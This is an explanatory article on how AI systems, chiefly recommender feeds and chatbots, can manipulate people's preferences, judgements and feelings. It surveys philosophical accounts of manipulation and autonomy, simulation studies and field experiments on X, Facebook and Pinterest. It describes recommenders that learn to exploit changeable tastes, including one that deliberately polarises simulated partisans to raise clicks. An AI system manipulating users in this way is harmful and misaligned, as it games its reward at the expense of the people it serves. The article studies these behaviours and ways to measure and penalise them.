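# How AI systems could manipulate what people want, judge and feel

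## What it means to manipulate a preference, a judgement or a feeling

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that works by getting around or exploiting a person's judgement. The systems at issue are recommender systems and chatbots, which people use every day. Recommender systems choose the videos, posts and products that people see online, and people consult chatbots for advice and increasingly for company. These systems could spread false beliefs. They could also change a person's preferences (what she wants, or ranks higher than something else), her judgement (her own assessment of what is true, good or worth doing) or her feelings. A company or a government could build a system for that purpose, or the effect could arise from training without anyone planning it.

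According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers long discussed manipulation mostly in passing, for instance in medical ethics, where many hold that it makes a patient's consent invalid. It also came up in discussions of advertising, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) traces the growth of public concern since 2016 to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a data firm was accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". There is still no agreed definition of manipulation, and the rival definitions differ on the cases that AI systems raise.

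Suppose Ruth plays the piano most evenings in January, but by December she watches short videos instead. She no longer wants to play, and she wants to watch the videos. Her preferences could have changed in several ways. A friend who loves the videos might have sent her the best ones, watched with her and told her, truthfully, that practising seemed to make her miserable. An advertising campaign might have shown cheerful people laughing at their phones and a lonely person at a piano. A video app might have filled her screen with whatever its software calculated would keep her watching. Or someone might have slipped her a drug over several months that dulled her pleasure in music and increased her appetite for novelty. She ends up wanting the same things in each case, so any difference between the cases must lie in how she came to want them.

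Most people would say that she was wronged in the case of the drug but not in the case of the friend. The drug resembles what writers on free will call manipulation, in which a mind is completely reprogrammed by brain engineering or brainwashing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation and distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging. The advertisement and the feed are harder to judge without a definition.

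### Hidden influence, bypassed reason, faulty states

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decisions by exploiting a weak point in how she makes them. The influence is hidden if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they happen in the open. Persuasion gives her reasons to weigh, and coercion removes her options. Deception is a form of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to steer someone covertly. A cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers when it puts the salad at eye level, but not when it posts nutrition labels.

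By this standard, the friend is not manipulative, the drug is a clear case of manipulation, and the feed is probably one too. Ruth knows that software picks her videos, but she does not know that her viewing record shows she is easiest to keep watching on Sunday nights.

A good deal of manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, is done openly, which is a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues suspect that an overt guilt-tripper has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues against the hidden-influence view with cases in which nobody hides anything. In one, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children, but she begins to waver, even though she knows exactly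 why the advertisements are there and who profits from them.

Klenk also makes a general argument against the view that manipulation has to be hidden. If it does, then a salesman has not manipulated a buyer who sees through his trick. Whether manipulation occurred would depend on the buyer's alertness instead of the salesman's conduct, and educating the public would look like a complete remedy. This argument seems weaker than the example of Zaire. Susser and colleagues also write that attempted covertness is what matters, so they can still say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer. Zaire's case is harder for them to explain, because the advertisements work on her even though she has nothing left to discover.

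Covertness nonetheless remains a common working criterion in AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their "full awareness or understanding". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, makes the weaker claim that manipulation is often covert.

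Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The drug fits this definition, as would subliminal advertising if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, though, the definition excludes nearly everything that people call manipulation, since even the target of a guilt trip goes on thinking. If it covers every non-rational influence instead, it includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for a job interview, and the infectious laugh of Ruth's friend. "Reason" can be broadened to include fitting emotions, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one still has to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which was the original question.

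Later versions describe manipulation as interference. For the philosopher Massimo Renzo, a manipulator uses our capacity to act for reasons to make us respond badly to them. This fits the advertisement fairly well, since it gives Ruth something that looks like a reason. Renzo's account leaves open whether the reasons that count are the ones she sees or the ones she has on some more objective view.

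Robert Noggle's 1996 account holds that mental states have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters to the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make her mental states fall short of these ideals. Iago does this to Othello, and the advertisement does it to Ruth if it makes her ashamed of an evening alone at the keyboard. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's theory the most significant of those that centre on the influencer's intention.

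This account does not explain pressure well, since a man who gives in to a sulking partner may see his situation accurately. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" of 2025 holds that pressure produces another sort of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement. It is too early to say whether that will convince people. The account explains preferences even less well. It is fairly clear what a false belief is, but much less clear what is faulty about Ruth wanting short videos more than Chopin, unless someone has already decided which is better for her. Because of such difficulties, some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition at all.

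### Reward, policy and horizon

The feed differs from the friend and the advertiser because no person chose Ruth's videos. A program picks each one using its record of what she has watched, for how long and at what hour. Its policy is the rule that turns this record into the next video. Engineers train this policy rather than writing it by hand. They pick a reward, a number such as minutes watched, and let the program make many choices for many users. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that choices that led to high reward become more likely. Ruth's interests affect the policy only to the extent that they affect the reward.

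The horizon is how many steps ahead the training counts reward. Suppose the app can offer Ruth either a piano lesson or comic clips each night. She watches a lesson for four minutes, then goes off to play. She watches the clips for only three minutes at first, but they shift her taste, so she watches longer on later nights.

| Minutes watched | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
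| Piano lessons | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Clips, if her taste shifts | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Clips, if her taste stays put | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A myopic system counts only the next step, so it compares four minutes with three and offers the lesson every night. Over three nights, the best policy is to offer the clips, because they yield fourteen minutes and the lesson yields twelve. If Ruth didn't change, the clips would yield three minutes less than the lesson. The system therefore has an influence incentive, which means it scores higher by changing the person than by leaving her as she would have been.

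### Four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) instead of proposing another definition.

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's choices to the things they affect, and from those things to the reward. If a path from choice to reward passes through Ruth's taste, the system has an incentive to change it. Shortening the period over which reward is counted removes the path through her taste on later nights, but some incentives remain, since an infuriating headline earns reward immediately. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because training may never find a strategy that exploits it. Manipulation can also occur without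 an incentive, since a language model may reproduce guilt trips simply because its training text contains them.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require consciousness. It is meant to separate a steady pattern from an accident, such as a gloomy clip that the feed shows once while trying things at random. They discuss testing for intent by changing how the world responds and seeing whether the system adapts. In the table above, if clips no longer shifted Ruth's taste, a system that adapted its policy would go back to piano lessons. That would be good evidence that the original policy exploited the shift. However, researchers have no agreed measure of intent, and they often cannot tell what model of the world a system has.

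Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking users about it is unreliable because people tend to answer yes to such questions, and even the designers may not understand what their system does. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she does not. Zaire fits neither description, because she knows of the influence and has not assented to it, but nobody has taken away any of her options.

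To judge whether the app harmed Ruth, it is better to compare her in December with what she would have become without it than with how she was in January. The January comparison would count every change as damage, including whatever she learned from the news, and she might have tired of the piano anyway. But "without the app" could mean with a rival app, random videos or no videos, and choosing among these depends partly on values. Some researchers avoid the problem by classing all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, even though the program is useful only because it changes what pupils believe.

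### Can a machine without intentions manipulate?

Most philosophers who write on manipulation think it requires a manipulator who intends something. There may be no such person behind Ruth's feed if the engineers only meant to show people what they would like. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty for systems that produce text and images, which can influence a user without any identifiable human intention behind the influence.

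In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues imagine an engineer at Instagram who trains an algorithm to suggest interesting videos, measuring interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing calls for insurrection next to advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching. The engineer was not trying to manipulate anybody, so a definition of manipulation that requires intention would wrongly exclude this case. But simply dropping intention makes the definition too broad. For example, Daniel, who is three months sober, is at dinner when he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning without manipulating him.

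Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the behaviour must be there partly because it tends to have this kind of effect. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks as it does. The insurrection videos do, since they are shown because such videos keep people watching for longer than they would rationally have chosen. Ruth's clips also meet it if training favoured them for that reason.

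Klenk reaches a similar view without requiring that the influence bypass reason. Under the 2021 definition, someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces aims with functions. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, whatever any designer intended. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm optimises for a goal, and its choices don't have the function of showing viewers why a video is worth watching. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this account to generative AI. The indifference view also counts a politician as manipulative if he gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments happen to win, a case that most other views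 miss.

The advertisement and the feed both count as manipulation on this view. The friend might too, despite his openness, if all he wanted was company and he would have sent the videos whether or not they gave Ruth any reason to watch. Klenk accepts results of this sort. Parents manipulate small children by this standard, but often quite properly, since manipulation is not wrong by definition. The drawback is that the view covers a lot of commercial software, which is built to produce an effect whether or not it gives users reasons. Klenk admits that the view still needs refining so that it doesn't count all generative AI as manipulative. It nevertheless seems the more usable approach for AI systems, because someone with access to the training records can investigate why a policy favours certain outputs, even if the system has no intentions.

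None of this excuses the company. Pepp and colleagues want firms to take precautions before releasing such algorithms. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that an AI system cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. They add that there are norms for how such systems ought to be, and that the people who design and use them have the corresponding duties.

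### Whose desire is it?

The usual complaint against manipulation is that it damages autonomy, which is governing one's life by values and judgements that are one's own. But manipulation doesn't always damage autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a woman into sticking to her own free decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to return. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides autonomy into agency, which is having real options and being able to act on one's values, and authenticity, which concerns whether those values are one's own. Ruth's agency seems intact, since the piano is still in the room, but her authenticity is in doubt.

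Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that the answer lies in desires about desires. An addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and if the craving wins, he acts on a desire he does not endorse. Gerald Dworkin developed a related theory in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. Ask Ruth in December, and she is glad to have lost interest in scales. If endorsement is all that autonomy takes, she is autonomous by every route, the drug included. (Dworkin's early version blocks this by requiring that the reflection itself be free of manipulation, which means that one needs an account of manipulation first.)

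Critics also ask what gives the higher desire its authority, and whether that authority depends on a still higher desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Appealing to satisfaction may stop the regress, but it makes Ruth's case a bigger problem for his view, because a sufficiently thorough influence would also remove the restlessness.

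In one of Alfred Mele's thought experiments, Sally is one of the gentlest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and replaces them with a killer's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes with a desire to kill a neighbour, and the desire fits everything she now values. Mele concludes that it matters how a person came by her values, and not only how well they fit together today. John Christman holds that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on it, including on how it arose. Prunkl concludes that watching what users do cannot establish whether a system manipulates them, and that researchers have to find out whether users endorse their decisions once they have had a chance to reflect.

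In the drug case, Christman's test probably gives the right answer as soon as Ruth finds out. With the feed, she would have to reconstruct a year of small choices, most of them her own taps on a screen, and nobody can see all of their own motives. Preferences also tend to shrink to fit the options available, which philosophers call adaptive preference formation. If the app stopped suggesting piano recordings in March, she might no longer miss them by June, without anyone having decided that she should stop. A theory based on history also needs a criterion for which histories spoil a desire, since Ruth's love of the piano may itself have begun with parents who made her practise at the age of six.

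Relational theorists hold that people develop their desires and their capacity to govern themselves through relationships with others. Lee notes in a review of their work that they reject certain historical interpretations of autonomy, not autonomy itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat recognition by others and self-respect as parts of autonomy, because a person can absorb other people's low opinion of her until she thinks she is incapable of running her own life. On this view, a friend's influence isn't automatically harmless. If Ruth's friend had spent the year telling her that she shouldn't trust her own taste, he might have done her more damage than the app.

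Theorists also disagree about whether the content of a desire matters. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts the view that any values are compatible with autonomy, so long as the person accepts them on her own, with the view that she must be able to revise them in light of reasonable values. If autonomy required reasonable values, we could object to the videos themselves, but someone else would then be judging how Ruth should spend her evenings.

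### Whether she can still change course

Ammann, in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, judges a change in someone's values by how it happens rather than by its result. The change is illegitimate if the person lacks the ability to determine and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes that ability. Ruth can limit her friend's influence by arguing with him or seeing less of him, but she has no such control over a drug she does not know she is taking. Ammann thinks existing recommender systems cause illegitimate change, because users have no meaningful part in the process and find it harder to correct course when the system orders what they see and shows them content that grips people in the moment, whatever they value.

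Ammann also expects values to become simpler under this pressure, because firms profit from customers they can predict. An AI assistant might improve its score by narrowing its user's tastes to burger and fries. A commenter on Ammann's essay partly disagrees, arguing that most recommenders at the time maximised only the chance of an immediate click. They could not plan to make anyone predictable, and clickbait may well make people less so. Any convergence of tastes under such a system would be a side effect, much as television changed how people consume information. The commenter sees influence that looks deliberate as a risk of training over many steps. The commenter adds that even a wholly benevolent company would face the problem, because it would have to specify which changes are legitimate and would probably get that wrong. Ammann largely agreed, and attributed much of the pressure towards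 uniformity to the economics around the software.

The test is more practical than the definitions of manipulation because we can apply it without establishing anyone's intentions or deciding whether pianos are better than videos. We can also apply it in April, while the change is still under way. It does need some refinement, since people sometimes choose a change because they won't be able to back out, as with a strict rehabilitation programme. A harder problem is that an influence can remove someone's wish to turn back while leaving the means to do so. Ruth can delete the app at any time, but by December the thought no longer occurs to her. Ammann's wording does not settle whether she has lost the ability to correct course or has merely stopped using it.

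## Recommender systems that change what their users like

A recommender system rewarded for clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting what people will click, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, regard changing people as a form of cheating in a news feed, because the system alters the task instead of solving it.

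Suppose a reader wants football half the time and politics the other half, and nothing in his record reveals which he wants at a given moment. If his feed has room for only one story, even the best software can't average more than one click in two. Now suppose a month of political stories makes him want politics nine times out of ten. A crude program that always shows politics then gets nine clicks in ten. The clicks rise because his wants are easier to predict, and he may enjoy politics no more than he used to enjoy football.

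### Where the incentive comes from

Some tastes earn more reward than others partly because they are more predictable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, mention two other reasons: a platform may have more content for some tastes, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones.

As with Ruth's piano lessons and comic clips, training that counts later clicks favours a policy that moves people towards tastes that produce more clicks. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because training counts a click from a user whose tastes have changed as much as any other click.

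The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the argument to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that the way to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that social media algorithms were already doing this. He thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable, and he partly blamed the algorithms for the resurgence of fascism.

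The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) questioned the claim that these systems change users to make them more predictable, calling it bold and surprising. Its author accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubted that existing ones did. Changing people is hard, the author argued, and the gain from making them more predictable could easily be lost in noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want. The author added that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may lead to many more clicks without changing what that person wants.

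Russell's argument is also incomplete, because a myopic algorithm gains nothing from next month's clicks. Krueger and colleagues address this by distinguishing several meanings of "having an incentive". An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is hidden if the system learns as though the incentive were not there, and revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A system may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn. A myopic recommender has an incentive to change users, but it is hidden because training never connects today's recommendation with next month's clicks.

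Krueger and colleagues showed that a system can start acting on a hidden incentive even if its reward doesn't change. They used population-based training, in which many copies of a system learn side by side and a program periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Each copy still learns only from its immediate reward. But a copy that happens to have made its surroundings easier scores highly when the program compares them, so its behaviour spreads.

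They tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so a myopic program should always defect. Programs with ordinary training did defect, but large populations under population-based training often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method, also kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even with no outer loop and with its horizon set to one step. The program tended to repeat its last move, so cooperation and high scores kept appearing together in its data. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee a myopic system.

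Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Showing a story increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top story came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems can't exploit the incentive. The researchers also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the game but poorly in the news simulation.

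*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) considers a system trained on long-run reward from the start, so the incentive to change users' preferences is easy to see. The paper defines a system as exploiting "user tampering" if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

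Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a program that showed each of them thirty political posts. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Some studies have found that seeing a lot of content from the other side can entrench people's views, so in the simulation each post from the opposing side raised a partisan user's later chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

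With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked them. By the second half, the users had become more left-wing, and the program showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist user, who could not be polarised in this simulation. The program used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

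Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler rule, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward. A company could apparently have given up the tampering without losing much reward, yet the program learned to tamper every time they retrained it. Their learning method probably matters here. They used a form of Q-learning that is mathematically guaranteed to approach the best policy, so it will eventually find even a small advantage. They avoided the deep-learning version that industry prefers because it might have settled on a good policy that didn't involve tampering. The blogger's doubt about noise is therefore still reasonable for real feeds.

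### Measuring how far a user has moved

To avoid this, an engineer would need to know, before releasing a recommender, how it would change people and which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate both.

The simulation represents a user's preferences at step *t* as a vector, or list of numbers, written $u_t$. Each item is a vector $x$ of the same length. The user's value for an item is $x^{\top}u_t$, the sum of the products of matching entries. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one, with higher-valued items more likely to be picked. The user's preferences then drift towards ones that the user expects the feed to satisfy, an idea taken from an economic theory of how people choose what to like.

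Real companies can observe slates and choices but not $u_t$, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on those two. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed rule for how users choose turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users chose. Researchers can then feed simulated choices back into the network to predict how preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. The method's main weakness is the assumed rule. In Carroll and colleagues' tests, the estimates were still good when the rule was somewhat wrong, but got worse as the error grew.

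They do not try to say which changes are bad. They name some changes they are willing to trust, called "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One baseline keeps the user's initial preferences fixed. Another, which they call natural preference shifts, is how the user would have changed with a recommender that picked items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance from a baseline is

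$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picked at step $t$, $u_t$ is what the user had come to prefer by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the user would have preferred under the baseline. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random outcomes. The formula measures how much more the user values these picks than the same user would have under the baseline.

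Suppose Ruth's feed has only two topics, music and comedy, and she starts with preferences of (0.6, 0.4). A music video is represented as (1, 0), so it is worth 0.6 to her, and a comedy video as (0, 1), so it is worth 0.4. Each comedy video she watches raises her preference for comedy by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, while music videos don't change her preferences.

| Five videos | Value by her preferences at the time | Value by her starting preferences | Distance |
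|---|---|---|---|
| All music | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| All comedy | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

As in the piano example, a myopic system chooses music, and one that counts all five steps chooses comedy. If the engineers subtract the distance from the reward, the reward for comedy falls to 2.0 and the second system chooses music too.

The result depends on the baseline. If Ruth's interest in comedy would have grown just as fast without the feed, the distance would be zero and comedy would win. Whether her January preferences should be the standard is a separate question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach, proposing limits on both the total change and the change at any one step, again relative to a baseline policy.

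In the main experiment, preferences had two dimensions and a fixed length, so each user's preferences were a direction on a circle. The simulated users started near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users choose more predictably around 80 degrees and most predictably around 270, so a recommender could get the most reward from users at 270. With random recommendations, users tended to drift towards 80. Long-horizon training drove them the other way, to a single spot. The myopic recommender also pushed them that way, but less strongly.

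The table gives the totals for three of the recommenders. The last column adds the other three, with small differences due to rounding.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

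The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but what users picked would have had almost no value to them under their original preferences. On the summed metric, it did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalised recommender.

The 40% figure is less impressive than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender to maximise this same sum. The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders is more informative, since neither was trained on the metric. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. More encouragingly, the penalty worked almost as well when they trained the recommender only on their learned model of users, with a sum of 15.52. A company might therefore be able to train such a system without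 first trying out manipulative policies on its customers.

All three studies used simulated users. The researchers decided how tastes would change, and the programs found ways to exploit those changes. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift in interests into their environment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. The simulations are good evidence that systems trained with common methods will exploit changeable tastes if doing so improves their scores enough, but they don't show how changeable real people's tastes are.

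### Experiments on X and Facebook

A field experiment has now found evidence that a feed can change people's views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, and they ran it without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

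About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative views than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but considerable for seven weeks on a different feed. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not measurably change. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the effect.

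Some of these outcomes are preferences, such as how someone ranks immigration against other issues, and others are judgements, such as whether they think prosecutors are treating Trump fairly.

Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one differed from those who stayed by 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many participants started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample is unlikely to explain this result.

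Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people follow explain this. In the feeds participants saw, conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, and posts by political activists 27% more likely, while posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. People who were new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the activists' posts would still appear after someone turned the algorithm off. The researchers checked what the chronological feeds of the newly switched users would contain, and found that posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common there than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

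This seems a good explanation, but the experiment does not fully establish it, because the researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same person. The two results come from different people, although Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain some of it.

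The finding affects how to interpret an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content that people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Because these users had already spent time with the algorithm, the trial tested only the effect of switching it off, which did not change political attitudes on X either. The algorithm could still have influenced users' politics before the trial began.

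This does not show that Meta's algorithm had changed anyone's views earlier. Facebook and X carry different material, and their owners want different things. Still, studies in which people left Facebook somewhat support the idea that followed accounts matter, because leaving removes those accounts along with the algorithm. In a 2018 study, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. A similar study in 2020 found fewer self-reported votes for Trump on balance, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

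In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's algorithm running and changed the position of particular posts. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. It moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three for measurement only, and 1,256 people completed it.

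Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Anger and sadness also changed by four or five points on a 100-point scale when people answered questions inside the feed, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between parties after seven weeks, but they compared whole feeds. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, and cut people's exposure to them by 91% in one arm.

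There was no significant change in how often people used X, or in how often they liked or shared posts. The differences in likes and shares were in the direction expected if hostile posts increased engagement, so a larger study might detect an effect. But on these figures, a system could make people noticeably more hostile within a week and get little or no extra reward. A system that can change users has an influence incentive only if the change increases its reward.

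### Has any feed been trained to do this?

None of these trials shows that a deployed feed was optimising for changed preferences. X's algorithm favoured posts with high engagement. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average, as those on the chronological feed. The algorithm may have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts drew immediate reactions. The owner's preferences may also have played a part. Either explanation would account for the shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues measured, even if the algorithm was not rewarded for changing opinions.

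It is hard to tell from viewing records whether a recommender system has changed people's tastes, because people watch different things as the system learns more about them, even if their tastes stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a week in 2022 when a Chinese video platform promoted short clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. The algorithm boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped boosting them for each user once one had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% in the group with the boost. Use of the app stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

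Luo and colleagues think some viewers had always liked celebrity videos, but the algorithm had shown them too few to detect this. After they reacted to the bedtime clips, it began to recommend more of the same. If that is right, the viewers' tastes didn't change. However, someone who acquired a taste for celebrity videos that week would leave a very similar record. The surveys on X are valuable because they measured people's opinions separately from what they clicked.

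At least some deployed feeds reward new interests. It is no longer safe to say, as the commenter on Ammann's essay did, that most recommenders pursue only the immediate click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest now trains its feeds to keep people engaged later in a session and bring them back to the site. Because a user's return the next month is too rare a signal and too hard to trace to any one recommendation, the system learns from earlier behaviour that tends to go with returning, such as saving an image after a long chain of related ones.

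One of the rewards Pinterest uses to train its recommender is for engagement outside a user's established interests. The software groups the user's past activity into clusters and checks whether a new item is unlike all of them. If the user engages with such an item, that example counts double in training. In a live test, saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users engaging with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Wang and colleagues believe that retention depends on more than reinforcing existing preferences, so they see this reward as helping people build connections to new uses of the site.

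Pinterest came closer than anything in the X or Meta trials to training a feed on changes in what people like. But it was broadening people's interests, whereas Russell feared that feeds would narrow them. Nothing in these results suggests that users became easier to satisfy. Some of the new interests may also have been old ones that the software had not detected, as with the celebrity videos.

A more direct test, based on the definition of user tampering, would compare the same recommender trained with users whose tastes respond to recommendations and with users whose tastes don't. Outside researchers can't do this with a commercial feed because they don't have the training system or the data. A platform already records what it shows people and what they choose, so it could at least approximate the test with a learned model of its users like the one Carroll and colleagues built.

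## Which version of a changing person should a machine serve?

Even if a platform could predict exactly how each recommendation would change each user, its engineers would still have to decide which of a user's preferences the system should satisfy, because she may want different things in December than she did in January. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this decision. Most methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, treat what a person wants as fixed.

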